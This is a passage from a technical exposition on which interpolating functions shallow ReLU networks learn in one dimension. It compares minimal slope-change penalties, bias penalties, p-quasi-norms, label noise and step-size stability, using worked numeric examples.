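Within the gap, the function must also stay inside a triangle. Its corners are the two data points and the point where the straight segments on either side of the gap would meet if extended. For the gap between 1 and 2, the corners are (1, 0), (1.5, 0) and (2, 1). Debarre and colleagues prove that the minimisers together fill these triangles completely, so no smaller region would contain them all.

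If the gap has length d and the slope changes at its ends are s and s′, with the same sign, the triangle reaches a distance of d·|s|·|s′| / (|s| + |s′|) from the straight segment. Between 1 and 2, this distance is 1·1·1/2 = 0.5. For dense samples of a smooth function with second derivative κ, each slope change is about κd and the distance is about |κ|d²/2, so halving the spacing cuts the distance to a quarter. With dense data, two minimisers can therefore have very different numbers of knots and still make nearly the same predictions between the data points. Hanin uses this kind of confinement to bound the prediction error.

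When several neighbouring gaps are open, the choices in them are linked. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (4, 16) are samples of x². The segment slopes are 1, 3, 5 and 7, all three interior signs are plus, and the minimal cost is 6. Following the lower edges of both triangles puts knots at 1.5 and 2.5, but the slope then drops from 5 to 3 at x = 2. The slopes are 1, 5, 3 and 7, and the cost is 4 + 2 + 4 = 10. To reach the minimum, the function has to be convex across the whole run of plus points, not only within each gap.

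Debarre and colleagues show that the minimiser is unique only if no two neighbouring interior points share a nonzero curvature sign, in which case it is the connect-the-dots interpolant. Three data points always meet this condition. Dense samples of a smooth function usually don't, because the sign changes only near inflection points, leaving most gaps open.

### The tie at cost 4

With the earlier tent of height h added between 1 and 2, the connect-the-dots interpolant has slope changes 1 + 2h at 1, −4h at 1.5, 1 + 2h at 2 and −2 at 3, and the cost is

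2·|1 + 2h| + 4·|h| + 2.

For positive h the total slope change is 4 + 8h, so the penalty rules out wild interpolants such as the tent with h = 100, whose total is 804. But the total is exactly 4 for any h between −0.5 and 0. At h = −0.5 the knots at 1 and 2 disappear, leaving the function that stays at 0 until 1.5, rises with slope 2 until 3 and is flat afterwards. Using the parabola (x − 1)² between 1 and 2 also gives a total of 4, since it passes through (1, 0) and (2, 1) and its slope climbs from 0 to 2.

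| interpolant of the five points | knots | value at 1.5 | total slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| connect-the-dots | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| tent with h = −0.25 | 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 0.25 | 4 |
| two-knot | 1.5, 3 | 0 | 4 |
| parabola between 1 and 2 | continuous bending, then 3 | 0.25 | 4 |
| another two-knot fit | 1.5, 3.5 | 0 | 6 |
| natural cubic spline | none | 0.306 | 5.31 |
| tent with h = 100 | 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 100.5 | 804 |

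The first four rows tie because a group of right-active knots at positions tⱼ contributes Σsⱼ(x − tⱼ) to its right and nothing to its left. That expression depends only on the sum of the slope changes and on their average position, weighted by size. Rearranging the group within a gap between data points therefore keeps every point fitted as long as the sum and the average position stay the same. If all the slope changes have the same sign, the total absolute slope change stays the same too. The minimisers for the five points are exactly the functions with a slope change of +2 spread over the stretch from 1 to 2 with average position 1.5, plus a knot at 3 with slope change −2. Any number of neurons can share the +2 without increasing the total.

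An interpolant with few knots can still have a large total slope change. The fit with knots at 1.5 and 3.5 overshoots to 4 at x = 3.5 before coming down to the last data point. Moving its second knot towards 4 makes the overshoot approach 5 and the total slope change grow without limit. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that the interpolants with the least total slope change always include one with the fewest possible knots, but many others with the fewest knots have a large total slope change.

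The tie also appears in trained networks. Savarese and colleagues fitted 10 points with networks of 20 and 100 neurons, using a squared loss and a penalty of λ = 10⁻⁵. Both networks reached the minimal cost of 4.35, but they computed visibly different functions. In one stretch, the slope changed gradually where it could have changed abruptly. Although this is only one dataset and two training runs, it shows that training can reach the minimal cost without connecting the dots with straight lines.

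The tie does not depend on the penalty being vanishingly small. Debarre and colleagues show that, for any λ > 0 and a strictly convex loss, all minimisers agree on the fitted values at the data points. They are therefore the cheapest interpolants of those fitted values, and the geometric rule applies again. With half the sum of squared residuals as the loss, the five fitted values are

−λ, λ, 1 + 2λ, 3 − 3λ, 3 + λ

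for λ up to 1/6. The slope changes at 1, 2 and 3 are 1 − λ, 1 − 6λ and −2 + 9λ. As long as λ is below 1/6, the first two are both positive and the gap between 1 and 2 stays open. At λ = 1/6 the bend at 2 vanishes and the minimiser becomes unique, with knots at 1 and 3, but it misses the target at 3 by half a unit.

Penalising only the weights therefore does not determine the number of knots or their positions. Penalising the biases as well selects a single interpolant, as Boursier and Flammarion showed in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023).

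### Testing knots and building a sparsest minimiser

Debarre and colleagues have a tool that shows where each knot may lie, called a dual certificate. It is a piecewise linear function η with the value of the curvature sign at each interior data point and the value 0 at and beyond the outermost ones. For the five points, η takes the values 0, 1, 1, −1 and 0 at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with straight lines in between. Every piecewise linear function f with knots tⱼ and slope changes sⱼ satisfies

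f(0) − f(1) − 2f(2) + 3f(3) − f(4) = Σ sⱼ·η(tⱼ).

The coefficients on the left are the slope changes of η at the five data points. The left side is zero for any straight line and equals η(t) for a single neuron max(0, x − t). For an interpolant, it is 0 − 0 − 2 + 9 − 3 = 4. Since |η| ≤ 1, Σ|sⱼ| is at least 4, and it equals 4 only if every upward knot lies where η = 1 and every downward knot lies where η = −1. Upward knots can then be anywhere from 1 to 2, and downward knots only at 3.

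An algorithm builds a sparsest minimiser from the connect-the-dots interpolant in at most two passes through the data. It groups the interior data points into runs of neighbours whose slope changes have the same nonzero sign, then merges neighbouring knots within each run in pairs. Each merged knot has the sum of the pair's slope changes, and its position is the average of their positions weighted by slope change. If a run has an odd number of knots, the first stays where it is and the rest are paired. In the five-point dataset, the run {1, 2} merges into a single knot at (1·1 + 1·2)/2 = 1.5 with slope change 2, and the run {3} keeps its knot, which gives the two-knot interpolant.

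No minimiser can have fewer knots than the merging procedure produces. Wherever three neighbouring data points don't lie on a line, the function must bend strictly between the outer two. A knot inside a gap can provide this bend for the data points at both ends of the gap, but a knot at a data point can provide it only for that point. A run of k points therefore needs at least k/2 knots, rounded up, which is the number the procedure uses.

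The sparsest arrangement of knots is unique for a run of even length and for a single point. A longer odd run leaves one degree of freedom. In the x² example, the three plus points need two knots. The first can lie anywhere from 1 to 1.5, and its position determines where the second lies between 2.5 and 3. So minimising the total slope change first and the number of knots second does not always pick a single function.

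### Why knots can lie at data points but need not

Ergen and Pilanci (2020), in *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, reach the same tie by turning training into a convex problem, in which every local minimum is a global one. After rescaling every neuron so that |w| = 1, the penalty is Σ|aⱼ|. If the list of possible neurons were finite, training would be an instance of the *Lasso*, a standard regression method that fits the targets with a weighted sum of given features and penalises the absolute sizes of the weights. But the bias, and so the knot, can take any value, which makes the list infinite.

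Duality removes the obstacle. Assign a number vₘ to each data point and maximise Σvₘyₘ, subject to

|Σ vₘ · max(0, ±xₘ + b)| ≤ 1

for both orientations and every bias b. This maximum equals the minimal cost of an interpolating network that is wide enough. The numbers vₘ must add up to zero, since otherwise a large bias would break the constraint. Given that, the sum inside the bars is a piecewise linear function of b that bends only when the knot crosses a data point and is constant once the knot lies beyond the data. Its largest value therefore occurs with the knot at a data point, and checking the knots at the data points is enough. For n data points the list shrinks to 2n candidate neurons, one right-active and one left-active at each point. *A Library of Mirrors* (2024) gives the same kind of Lasso, with breakpoints at data points, and extends it to narrow networks with more layers.

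*Black Boxes and Looking Glasses* (2024) states that the Lasso and the training problem have the same optimal value, and that one can rebuild an optimal network from any optimal Lasso solution. However, an optimal network need not appear among the Lasso solutions. For the five points, the Lasso with a vanishing penalty always joins the data points with straight segments, because its features bend only at data points. It therefore can't return the two-knot interpolant, which has the same total slope change and one knot fewer.

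Ergen and Pilanci show that every position in a gap is equally good for a knot if the numbers vₘ of the neuron's active data points add up to zero, because moving the knot within the gap then leaves the constraint value unchanged. For the five points, an optimal choice of v is (1, −1, −2, 3, −1), the same coefficients as in the certificate identity. A right-active neuron with its knot between 1 and 2 is active at 2, 3 and 4, where the sum is −2 + 3 − 1 = 0. In the other three gaps the sums are −1, 2 and −1, so an optimal network has no knots inside them.

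Ergen and Pilanci also trained a network from small initial weights on one-dimensional data, and every knot landed on a data point. They present their theory as an explanation, but their non-uniqueness result weakens it, because other knot positions in any open gap would have given the same penalty. Something else must explain why all the knots in such gaps landed on data points, and one possible cause is that knots get trapped there during training from small weights.

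## Which penalties pick the interpolant with the fewest knots

Interpolants with the same total slope change tie because the penalty leaves out the biases. Penalising the biases too breaks the tie, because a slope change then adds more to the penalty the further its knot lies from x = 0. Nakhleh and Nowak instead break it by raising each slope change to a power below 1 before adding them up. On the five-point dataset, both penalties select the function with knots at 1.5 and 3, which has the fewest knots possible. When four or more neighbouring data points share a curvature sign, either penalty can select a function with more knots than the data need.

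### The cost of a knot when the biases count

The penalty on one neuron is now ½(a² + w² + b²). The smallest penalty that rescaling the neuron can reach is

|a| · √(w² + b²) = |a|·|w| · √(1 + b²/w²) = |c| · √(1 + t²),

where c is the neuron's slope change and t = −b/w is the position of its knot. The earlier neuron with a = 2, w = 3 and b = −6 has a slope change of 6 at t = 2. Its penalty is ½(4 + 9 + 36) = 24.5, and rescaling lowers it to 6√5 ≈ 13.4. With free biases the minimum was 6.

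The minimum occurs where a² = w² + b², which is the balance δ = 0 from the discussion of moving knots. Weight decay on all three parameters shrinks δ exponentially at rate 2λ, so every neuron moves towards the scaling that minimizes its penalty.

A knot at position t with slope change c can be drawn as the arrow c·(t, 1) in the plane. The arrow's length is the knot's contribution to the penalty, and its direction gives t.

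Boursier and Flammarion extend the formula beyond functions that a finite network can compute. For a network with a free skip connection, they prove that the lowest penalty needed to represent or approximate f is

∫ √(1 + x²) · |f″(x)| dx

if f is Lipschitz, meaning that its slopes are bounded, and infinite otherwise. Bending far from zero has to die out quickly for this integral to be finite. A function with f″(x) = 1/(1 + x²) has a total slope change of π, but its cost with penalised biases is infinite.

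Without the skip connection, the penalty also applies to the straight part of the function. Savarese and colleagues' formula for free biases, the larger of A and |B|, equals A plus the distance from B to the interval [−A, A]. Boursier and Flammarion's formula has the same form, but the distance is measured in a plane because the penalty depends on both the slope and the height of the straight part.

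Training with a small λ approaches the exact fit of smallest norm. The minimiser of the penalised loss has a total no higher than that fit's, and its loss cannot be lower than an exact fit's, so its norm cannot be larger. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves that, with weight decay on every parameter, biases included, the minimisers stay bounded and accumulate only at parameter settings of minimal norm as λ goes to zero. The network there has no free skip connection, but the same comparison works with one, because fitting the data keeps the connection's two parameters bounded.

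### Merging two knots into one

Take two knots in the same gap, at t₁ and t₂, with slope changes c₁ and c₂ of the same sign. Replace them with a single knot of slope change c₁ + c₂ at their weighted mean

t = (c₁t₁ + c₂t₂) / (c₁ + c₂).

As with free biases, every data point stays fitted, because the pair's total slope change and average position are the same as before.

Merging the two knots lowers the penalty because √(1 + t²) is strictly convex, so its value at a weighted mean of two different points is lower than the weighted mean of its values at those points. In the arrow picture, the new arrow is the sum of the two old ones, and the sum of two arrows pointing in different directions is shorter than the sum of their lengths. On the five points, the knots at 1 and 2 have a combined penalty of √2 + √5 ≈ 3.650, while a single knot at 1.5 with slope change 2 has a penalty of 2√3.25 ≈ 3.606.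 Adding 2√10 for the knot at 3 gives totals of 9.975 and 9.930.

Two knots of opposite sign in one gap also add more penalty than necessary, but merging them fully can put the new knot outside the gap. In that case, Boursier and Flammarion merge only part of one knot with the other. Suppose the slope changes are +3 at 1.2 and −1 at 1.8. A full merger would put the knot at 0.9, beyond the data point at 1. Merging only 0.25 of the +3 with the −1 produces a slope change of −0.75 at 2 and leaves +2.75 at 1.2. The interpolant keeps its values at all data points, and the penalty falls from 6.75 to 5.97.

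A minimiser therefore has at most one knot in each gap between neighbouring data points, if we assign a knot at a data point to one of the gaps beside it. It has no knots outside the range of the data, because the unpenalised skip connection can replace a knot there without increasing the penalty. With n data points, a minimiser has at most n − 1 knots, but it can have infinitely many if the biases are not penalised.

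### Computing the minimiser

With one knot per gap, the slopes at the data points determine the whole function. Let δᵢ be the slope of the segment from xᵢ to xᵢ₊₁, and let sᵢ be the slope with which the function arrives at xᵢ. To hit both data points with one knot in between, sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ must lie on opposite sides of δᵢ, or equal it. The knot's arrow is

(sᵢ₊₁ − δᵢ)·(xᵢ₊₁, 1) − (sᵢ − δᵢ)·(xᵢ, 1),

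and its length g(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) is the cost of crossing the gap. Boursier and Flammarion turn this into a dynamic program, which solves the problem one gap at a time from the end. If Vᵢ(s) is the lowest cost of fitting the points after xᵢ when the function arrives there with slope s, then

Vᵢ(s) = min over s′ of [ g(s, s′) + Vᵢ₊₁(s′) ], with Vₙ = 0.

This form covers data to the right of zero. When the data lie on both sides of zero, one such program runs from each end, and the two join in the gap that contains zero. The numerical solution restricts each slope to a grid between the slopes of the two neighbouring segments.

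On the five points, the function starts flat, and arriving at x = 3 with slope 2 costs 2√10 for the final bend. What remains is the slope s on arrival at x = 2. For s between 1 and 2, the gap before it needs a knot at 2 − 1/s with slope change s, and a knot at 2 supplies the missing 2 − s. The total is

√(s² + (2s − 1)²) + (2 − s)·√5 + 2√10.

At s = 1, the function is the connect-the-dots interpolant, and its penalty is 9.975. The penalty falls steadily to 9.943 at s = 1.5 and 9.930 at s = 2, where the knot at 2 disappears. It rises again for larger slopes.

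Boursier and Flammarion prove that the minimiser is unique for every dataset. If there were two, their average would also fit the data with no larger a penalty, so it would be a minimiser too. If the two had knots at different places in the same gap, the average would have both knots, and merging them would lower the penalty. The remaining case is two functions with the same knot positions but different slopes. To rule this out, Boursier and Flammarion show that on each side of δᵢ the function Vᵢ is either strictly convex or a straight line of steepness √(1 + xᵢ²). By the triangle inequality, the changes in penalty inside and outside a gap then cannot cancel.

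The five-point example can be checked directly with Debarre and colleagues' certificate. When biases are penalised, |η(t)| may be as large as √(1 + t²) instead of 1. The piecewise linear η with values 0, 1.387, 2.219, −3.162 and 0 at the data points obeys this bound and reaches it only at 1.5 and 3. The minimum penalty is therefore 9.930, and only the interpolant with knots at 1.5 and 3 attains it.

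### When the cheapest function has the fewest knots

Boursier and Flammarion prove that if no run of points with the same nonzero curvature sign is longer than three points, the minimiser has the fewest possible knots, which is k/2 rounded up for each run of k points. The five-point dataset meets this condition.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For a run of exactly four points, Boursier and Flammarion state an exact test, without printing its proof. The sparsest function merges the first pair into a knot at t₁ and the second pair into a knot at t₂, and it is straight in the middle gap, from x = p to x = q. Their inequality between inner products simplifies to one between angles, since arctan t is the angle of a knot's arrow:

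(arctan p − arctan t₁) + (arctan t₂ − arctan q) ≥ arctan q − arctan p.

If the condition holds, the minimiser has two knots in the run. Otherwise, the middle gap spans such a large angle that moving some bending into it from both sides lowers the penalty.

For targets (x − 2.5)² at x = 0, 1, …, 5, the slope of the piecewise-linear interpolant through the points increases by 2 at each of the four interior points. Merging these knots in pairs gives knots at 1.5 and 3.5. The left side of the test is 0.168 and the right side is 0.142, so the minimiser has these two knots. Shifting the inputs to x = −2.5, −1.5, …, 2.5 with the same targets moves the merged knots to −1 and 1. The left side is then 0.644 and the right side is 0.927, so the test fails. The two-knot function has a penalty of 8√2 ≈ 11.31, while the minimiser has a penalty of 11.2 and three knots, at −4/3, 0 and 4/3, with slope changes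 2.4, 3.2 and 2.4.

No simple test is known for longer runs. Boursier and Flammarion report that on random data with long convex stretches, such as 35 points, the minimiser is rarely among the sparsest interpolants. It seems that it can have close to 34 knots, the upper bound, when 17 would be enough. They also cite work by Chistikov and colleagues showing that implicit bias sometimes leads to a sparsest interpolant instead of the one with the smallest norm. These two interpolants can differ only on data with a run of at least four.

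### The position of zero

Shifting all inputs by the same amount leaves the total slope change the same, but it changes √(1 + t²) at every knot. When the five points are shifted so that zero is at the middle one, the penalty changes, but the two-knot function still has the smallest penalty, 5.06.

With a run of three points, moving the origin can change which function the penalty selects. For the samples of x² at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sparsest interpolants have a free slope u between 3 and 5 at the middle point. With the origin at the left end, the penalty is smallest at u = 4.8, and the knots are at about 1.47 and 2.91. With the origin at the middle point, it is smallest at u = 4, and the knots are at about 1.33 and 2.67 in the original coordinates. At x = 2.5, where x² is 6.25, the two functions predict 6.4 and 6.

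Far from zero, √(1 + t²) is almost a straight line, so the interpolants are nearly tied again. If the five inputs were 100 to 104 instead of 0 to 4, merging the first two knots would lower a penalty of 409 by only about 2·10⁻⁷. The theorem still guarantees a unique minimiser, but the difference is too small to affect any realistic training run. Centring the inputs makes the preference for merging knots much stronger. Boursier and Flammarion don't think the dependence on zero is necessarily a defect, and cite work by Nacson and colleagues suggesting that uncentred data can help a network learn relevant features.

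When an outermost gap between inputs contains zero, connecting the dots may not give the smallest penalty. For the points (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1), connecting the dots puts a knot at 2 and gives a penalty of √5 ≈ 2.24. A function with slope −0.6 up to x = 0.5 and slope 1 afterwards also fits, with a penalty of 1.79. Boursier and Flammarion's lemma that each slope lies between those of the neighbouring segments would keep the function straight across the first gap, so it needs an exception when the product of the two inputs bounding an outermost gap is below −1. The function with the smallest penalty still has one knot, the fewest possible. For classification, where penalising biases also makes the minimiser unique, Drabik and colleagues avoid the corresponding case by an assumption on where the inputs lie.

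### Raising slope changes to a power below one

Nakhleh and Nowak leave the biases out and penalise the sum of |a·w|ᵖ over the neurons, for some p between 0 and 1. Mathematicians call such a sum, after taking its 1/p-th power, a quasi-norm, because it violates the triangle inequality that a norm obeys. If no two neurons share a knot, the penalty is

Σ |cⱼ|ᵖ,

the sum over the knots of their slope changes raised to the power p. At p = 1 it is the total slope change, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the number of knots.

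Merging two knots lowers the penalty because |c₁ + c₂|ᵖ is less than |c₁|ᵖ + |c₂|ᵖ whenever both slope changes are nonzero. The reduction depends only on the sizes of the slope changes, so the position of zero doesn't matter. With p = ½, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for the knots at 1 and 2, and √2 ≈ 1.414 for the merged knot.

| interpolant of the five points | knots | total slope change | cost with penalised biases | cost with p = ½ |
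|---|---|---|---|---|
| connect-the-dots | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 9.975 | 3.414 |
| tent with h = −0.25 | 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 4 | 9.952 | 3.828 |
| two-knot | 1.5, 3 | 4 | 9.930 | 2.828 |
| another two-knot fit | 1.5, 3.5 | 6 | 18.166 | 3.414 |

The last row has as few knots as the winner, but both penalties reject it because of its large slope change at 3.5.

Nakhleh and Nowak's geometric theorem describes every minimiser for 0 < p < 1. The function is straight wherever Hanin's rule requires it, so an isolated point of nonzero curvature has its knot at that point. A run of two points has a single knot between them, where the outer segments meet when extended. In a longer run, the function enters and leaves along the outer segments, and at each interior point it has a single slope between those of the two segments that meet there.

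Functions of this kind also have the smallest possible total slope change, so the penalty cannot select a sparse function with huge overshoots. They are never steeper than the steepest segment between data points. They have at most N − 2 knots for N data points, one fewer than Boursier and Flammarion's general bound.

The theorem leaves only the slopes inside long runs undetermined. The penalty is a strictly concave function of those slopes, so its minimum lies at an extreme point. Each free slope must then equal the slope of one of the two segments meeting at its data point, so a run of k ≥ 3 points has only 2^(k−2) candidates.

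The penalty of each candidate interpolant is a sum of exponentials in p, and two different sums of this kind can be equal at only finitely many values of p. The minimiser is therefore unique for all but finitely many p. As p falls to zero, each penalty approaches the candidate's number of knots, so below some threshold p* the minimiser is a sparsest interpolant.

Uniqueness here refers to the set of absolute slope changes. For samples of x² at the integers 0 to 4, one candidate has slope changes of 2 then 4, and another has 4 then 2. These two functions are different but have the same penalty for every p.

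Nakhleh and Nowak show that every p below 1 gives a sparsest interpolant if no run is longer than two points. The same holds for runs of three, since both candidates listed for such a run have two knots. On the centred six-point parabola, every p below 1 selects the two knots at −1 and 1, whereas the bias penalty selected three knots.

A moderate p can still select more knots than necessary when the slope changes differ greatly in size. Suppose four consecutive points have slope changes 0.01, 1, 1 and 0.01. The two-knot function merges each small change with a large one, and its penalty at p = ½ is 2√1.01 ≈ 2.010. Merging the two large changes and keeping the small ones takes three knots, but the penalty is only √2 + 0.2 ≈ 1.614. The two-knot function has the smaller penalty only when p is below about 0.18. Penalising the biases also selects three knots if the points are evenly spaced.

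Nakhleh and Nowak call Boursier and Flammarion's limit on run length rather restrictive. Their own guarantee covers every dataset, but using it requires knowing how small p must be, and they have no efficient way to compute this threshold, p*. Their proof only provides a way to estimate p* by examining exponentially many candidates.

### Whether training gets there

Both sets of theorems describe global minimisers, and neither shows that gradient training reaches one. Boursier and Flammarion do not address optimisation. Their problem is convex when stated in terms of functions, so an interpolant that no small change can improve has the lowest penalty, but this does not settle what happens in parameter space. The preference for fewer knots can also be slight. On the five points, with the λ = 10⁻³ they use in their experiments, the objectives for two and three knots differ by less than 5·10⁻⁵.

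With p below 1, the problem is not convex even in terms of functions. Take p = ½ and three consecutive, evenly spaced points with slope changes 4, 2 and 3. One candidate has slope changes 4 and 5 and a penalty of 4.236, and the other has 6 and 3 and a penalty of 4.182. Moving from the first to the second while keeping the fit exact raises the penalty to 4.243 before it falls. Adding knots doesn't avoid this increase, because the penalty on a tiny slope change rises infinitely steeply from zero. The first candidate is therefore a local minimum, where training can stop.

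Nakhleh and Nowak's training algorithm replaces |c|ᵖ at every step with its tangent line at the neuron's previous value. The line's slope, p·|c|^(p−1), is the neuron's weight in the penalty, so the algorithm shrinks small contributions much more strongly. At p = 0.4, a neuron with |c| = 1 gets weight 0.4 and one with |c| = 0.01 gets weight 6.3. The algorithm sets a neuron to zero when its contribution falls below λ times its weight.

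They tested it with 80 neurons on the points (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 0), whose unique sparsest interpolant has knots at −1, 0.5 and 2. After 100,000 epochs (passes through the data) from the same random start, only the network trained with p = 0.4 had reached it. The networks trained with p = 0.7 and p = 1 each kept one extra neuron of small magnitude, with its knot just before 0.5. This is unsurprising for p = 1, since splitting the middle knot does not increase the penalty. For p = 0.7, however, the three-knot function is the unique minimiser by the theorem, because the longest run has two points. The extra neuron there is therefore a failure of the optimisation, not the penalty. One dataset and one random start cannot show how often such failures occur.

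## How label noise and large step sizes limit the knots

Training can limit the knots even without a penalty on the parameters, either because the targets contain random errors that are redrawn at every step or because the step size is too large for training to settle in a sharply curved minimum. Both effects depend on how strongly the network's outputs at the training points respond to small changes in the parameters, and both are weak near the ends of the data.

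### Why fresh label noise keeps the network moving

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies stochastic gradient descent on the squared error. Each step uses one training point and adds new random noise to its target. The noise averages to zero, so a network that fits the clean targets exactly still has the lowest average loss. But the noise leaves a nonzero residual at every step, so training continues even after an exact fit.

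Near an exact fit, small parameter changes in some directions, called sensitive here, alter the outputs at the training points, while the rest leave them all unchanged to first order. With five data points, there are at most five independent sensitive directions, however many parameters the network has. An error in the label of xᵢ pushes the parameters along the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), which lies within the sensitive directions, and the loss then pulls them back.

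Let η be the step size, σ² the variance of the label noise, and γ the mean squared change in the outputs per unit change in the parameters along one sensitive direction. Each step multiplies the parameters' displacement in that direction by about 1 − 2ηγ and adds a random push with variance 4η²σ²γ. These two effects balance when the displacement has variance of about ησ². Since γ cancels, the parameters fluctuate by about the same amount in every sensitive direction.

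A displacement δ changes the output at xᵢ by about ∇f(xᵢ)·δ. The jitter therefore adds an average squared error of ησ²·R, where

R = (1/n) · Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

is the mean squared length of the gradients at the n training points. Exact fits with a smaller R suffer less from the jitter. Nothing holds the parameters in place along the other directions, so they drift through the set of exact fits towards smaller R, by about η²σ²·∇R per step. This has one more factor of η than ordinary learning, so the network first fits the data and then simplifies much more slowly. (In their introduction, Blanc and colleagues use the noise's standard deviation where this calculation has its variance. Their theorem assumes unit variance, so the two agree there.)

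By the theorem, if η is small and R can still fall along the set of exact fits, the parameters almost certainly move a distance of order η^0.4 within η^(−1.6) steps, and R falls by a similar amount. If R is level to first order along that set, the parameters stay close to where they started for at least that many steps. When the loss is half the mean squared residual, R at an exact fit also equals the sum of the curvatures of the loss in all directions. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) obtains a regulariser close to this sum when the step size is small.

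Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 12 one-dimensional points. Without label noise, five random initialisations led to five visibly different exact fits. With label noise, ten initialisations all led to simple piecewise linear fits. In another run, the learned curve had a length of about 5.2 without the noise and 4.3 with it. Most of the shortening came long after the training error had fallen close to zero.

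The drift occurs only when both layers train. If only the output weights change, the gradient at xᵢ consists of the fixed numbers max(0, wxᵢ + b), so R is constant. Label noise may also help a network leave the kernel regime. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) proves such a transition for linear networks and leaves nonlinear activations to future work.

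### What the drift minimises in one dimension

Consider one neuron a·max(0, wx + b) and a data point xⱼ where it is active. The derivatives of its output with respect to a, w and b are wxⱼ + b, axⱼ and a. The neuron therefore adds

Σ [ (wxⱼ + b)² + a²(1 + xⱼ²) ]

to n·R, with the sum over its active points. The skip connection adds only a constant, because its derivatives are xⱼ and 1 whatever its parameters are. It can correct for the orientation of a neuron at no cost.

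The smallest value that rescaling the neuron can reach is

2·|c| · √( Σ (xⱼ − t)² ) · √( Σ (1 + xⱼ²) ),

where c is the slope change and t the knot. This is a total slope change in which each knot has its own weight.

Merging two neurons lowers the weighted norm if they have the same orientation, lie in the same gap and have slope changes of the same sign, because the first square root is strictly convex in t. Merging does not lower the norm if the neurons are active at only one data point, because the square root is then a straight line in t. *On Sparsity in Overparametrised Shallow ReLU Networks* (De Dios and Bruna, 2020) uses this kind of convexity to prove that minimisers of such weighted norms need only finitely many neurons. The weight printed in the paper omits the factor √(Σ(1 + xⱼ²)), which jumps when the knot crosses a data point, so the argument applies here within each gap but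 not directly across gaps.

Blanc and colleagues prove that if an exact fit switches between convex and concave more often than the data require between the first and last points, some tiny change to the parameters keeps the fit and lowers R. For example, suppose three neighbouring points require an upward bend, but the function bends down before the middle point and up after it, and both bends come from right-active neurons. Slightly reducing the first neuron's w, while adjusting its b to keep its output at the middle point the same, lowers its activation at every point further right. The second neuron's activation can then be reduced so that the two changes cancel in the network's output. The output weights stay the same, and R goes down.

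Label noise therefore favours the fewest changes of convexity, which is a weaker condition than the fewest knots. Fitting the five data points requires one change, from convex to concave. The connect-the-dots interpolant, the two-knot fit and the fit with a parabola between 1 and 2 each have one.

R does not settle the matter either, because its value depends on the derivative a ReLU has exactly at its knot. Blanc and colleagues set this derivative to 0, which makes n·R (without the constant from the skip connection) 26.2 for connecting the dots and 27.4 for the fit with knots at 1.5 and 3. If the derivative is 1, they are 36.9 and 31.7, and the order reverses. In real training the jitter moves knots back and forth across the data points, so neither convention describes it well. The general theorem does not apply to ReLU networks, since it requires smooth ones. Blanc and colleagues claim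 only that the two results together suggest what to expect.

A further weakness of R is that it doesn't depend on where a right-active neuron's knot falls in the last gap, between x = 3 and x = 4. Such a neuron is active at only one data point, x = 4, and must contribute −2 there to bring the two-knot fit down to the last target. This adds 2·2·√17 ≈ 16.5 to R. A knot at 3.9 would let the function climb to 4.8 before dropping to 3, and R would be no larger.

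This setting has a skip connection, no weight decay and noise only on the targets. Gaussian noise added to the updates pushes the parameters in every direction, including along the set of exact fits. De Dios and Bruna note that this noise leads to a smooth spread of neurons instead of a sparse set. If weight decay is also added and the level of this noise goes to zero, the fit of a very wide network has corners again, and Shevchenko and colleagues prove that it has at most three knots between neighbouring data points.

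### Stable minima

Step size limits the knots even when the targets and the updates contain no noise. From here on, the loss is half the mean of the squared residuals, and the numbers depend on this choice. Near a minimum, along a direction with curvature λ, the loss rises by about ½λz² at distance z from the minimum. One gradient step with step size η multiplies z by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training leaves the minimum. A *stable minimum* is therefore one where the largest curvature, given by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, is at most 2/η. This condition is also necessary for stochastic gradient descent, because its average step is the ordinary gradient step.

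Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, turn this condition into a condition on knots. Their network has a trainable output constant but no skip connection. Parameter settings that produce the same function can have different loss curvatures, so Mulayoff and colleagues call a function stable if at least one of its settings is stable.

At an exact fit the matrix of second derivatives is the average of ∇f(xⱼ)∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ over the data points. Its largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the *average* gradient, which is simple to work out. The output constant contributes 1. For a neuron that is active at a fraction p of the data points, let m be the mean of those points and D their mean distance from the knot. The averaged derivatives with respect to a, w and b have sizes p|w|D, p|a||m| and p|a|, and their squares add up to

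p²·[ w²D² + a²(1 + m²) ] ≥ 2·|aw| · p²·D·√(1 + m²).

The inequality is again the one between arithmetic and geometric means. Taking the smaller of the values for the two orientations gives

largest curvature ≥ 1 + 2·Σ |cⱼ|·g(tⱼ),

where g(t) is the smaller of

P(X > t)² · E[X − t | X > t] · √(1 + E[X | X > t]²)

and

P(X < t)² · E[t − X | X < t] · √(1 + E[X | X < t]²),

and X is a training input picked at random. A stable minimum has curvature at most 2/η, so

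Σ |cⱼ|·g(tⱼ) ≤ 1/η − ½.

A larger step size therefore allows less change in slope. The weight g is largest near the middle of the data. It falls quickly towards either end because it contains the square of the fraction of data points beyond the knot. It is zero outside the data, because a neuron with its knot there outputs either zero at every training point or a linear function across all of them.

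### Step sizes on the five points

For the five points, g is 0.179 at 1.5, 0.582 at 2.5, about 0.165 just past 3, and 0.016 at 3.9. If we start with the two-knot fit whose second knot is slightly to the right of 3 and add a tent of height h between 1.25 and 1.75, the resulting function fits all five points for every h.

| exact fit | value at 1.5 | Σ\|c\|·g | ruled out for η above |
|---|---|---|---|
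| two knots, no tent | 0 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| same, second knot at 3.9 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| tent with h = 1 | 1 | 2.83 | 0.30 |
| tent with h = 10 | 10 | 28.6 | 0.034 |
| tent with h = 100 | 100 | 286 | 0.0035 |

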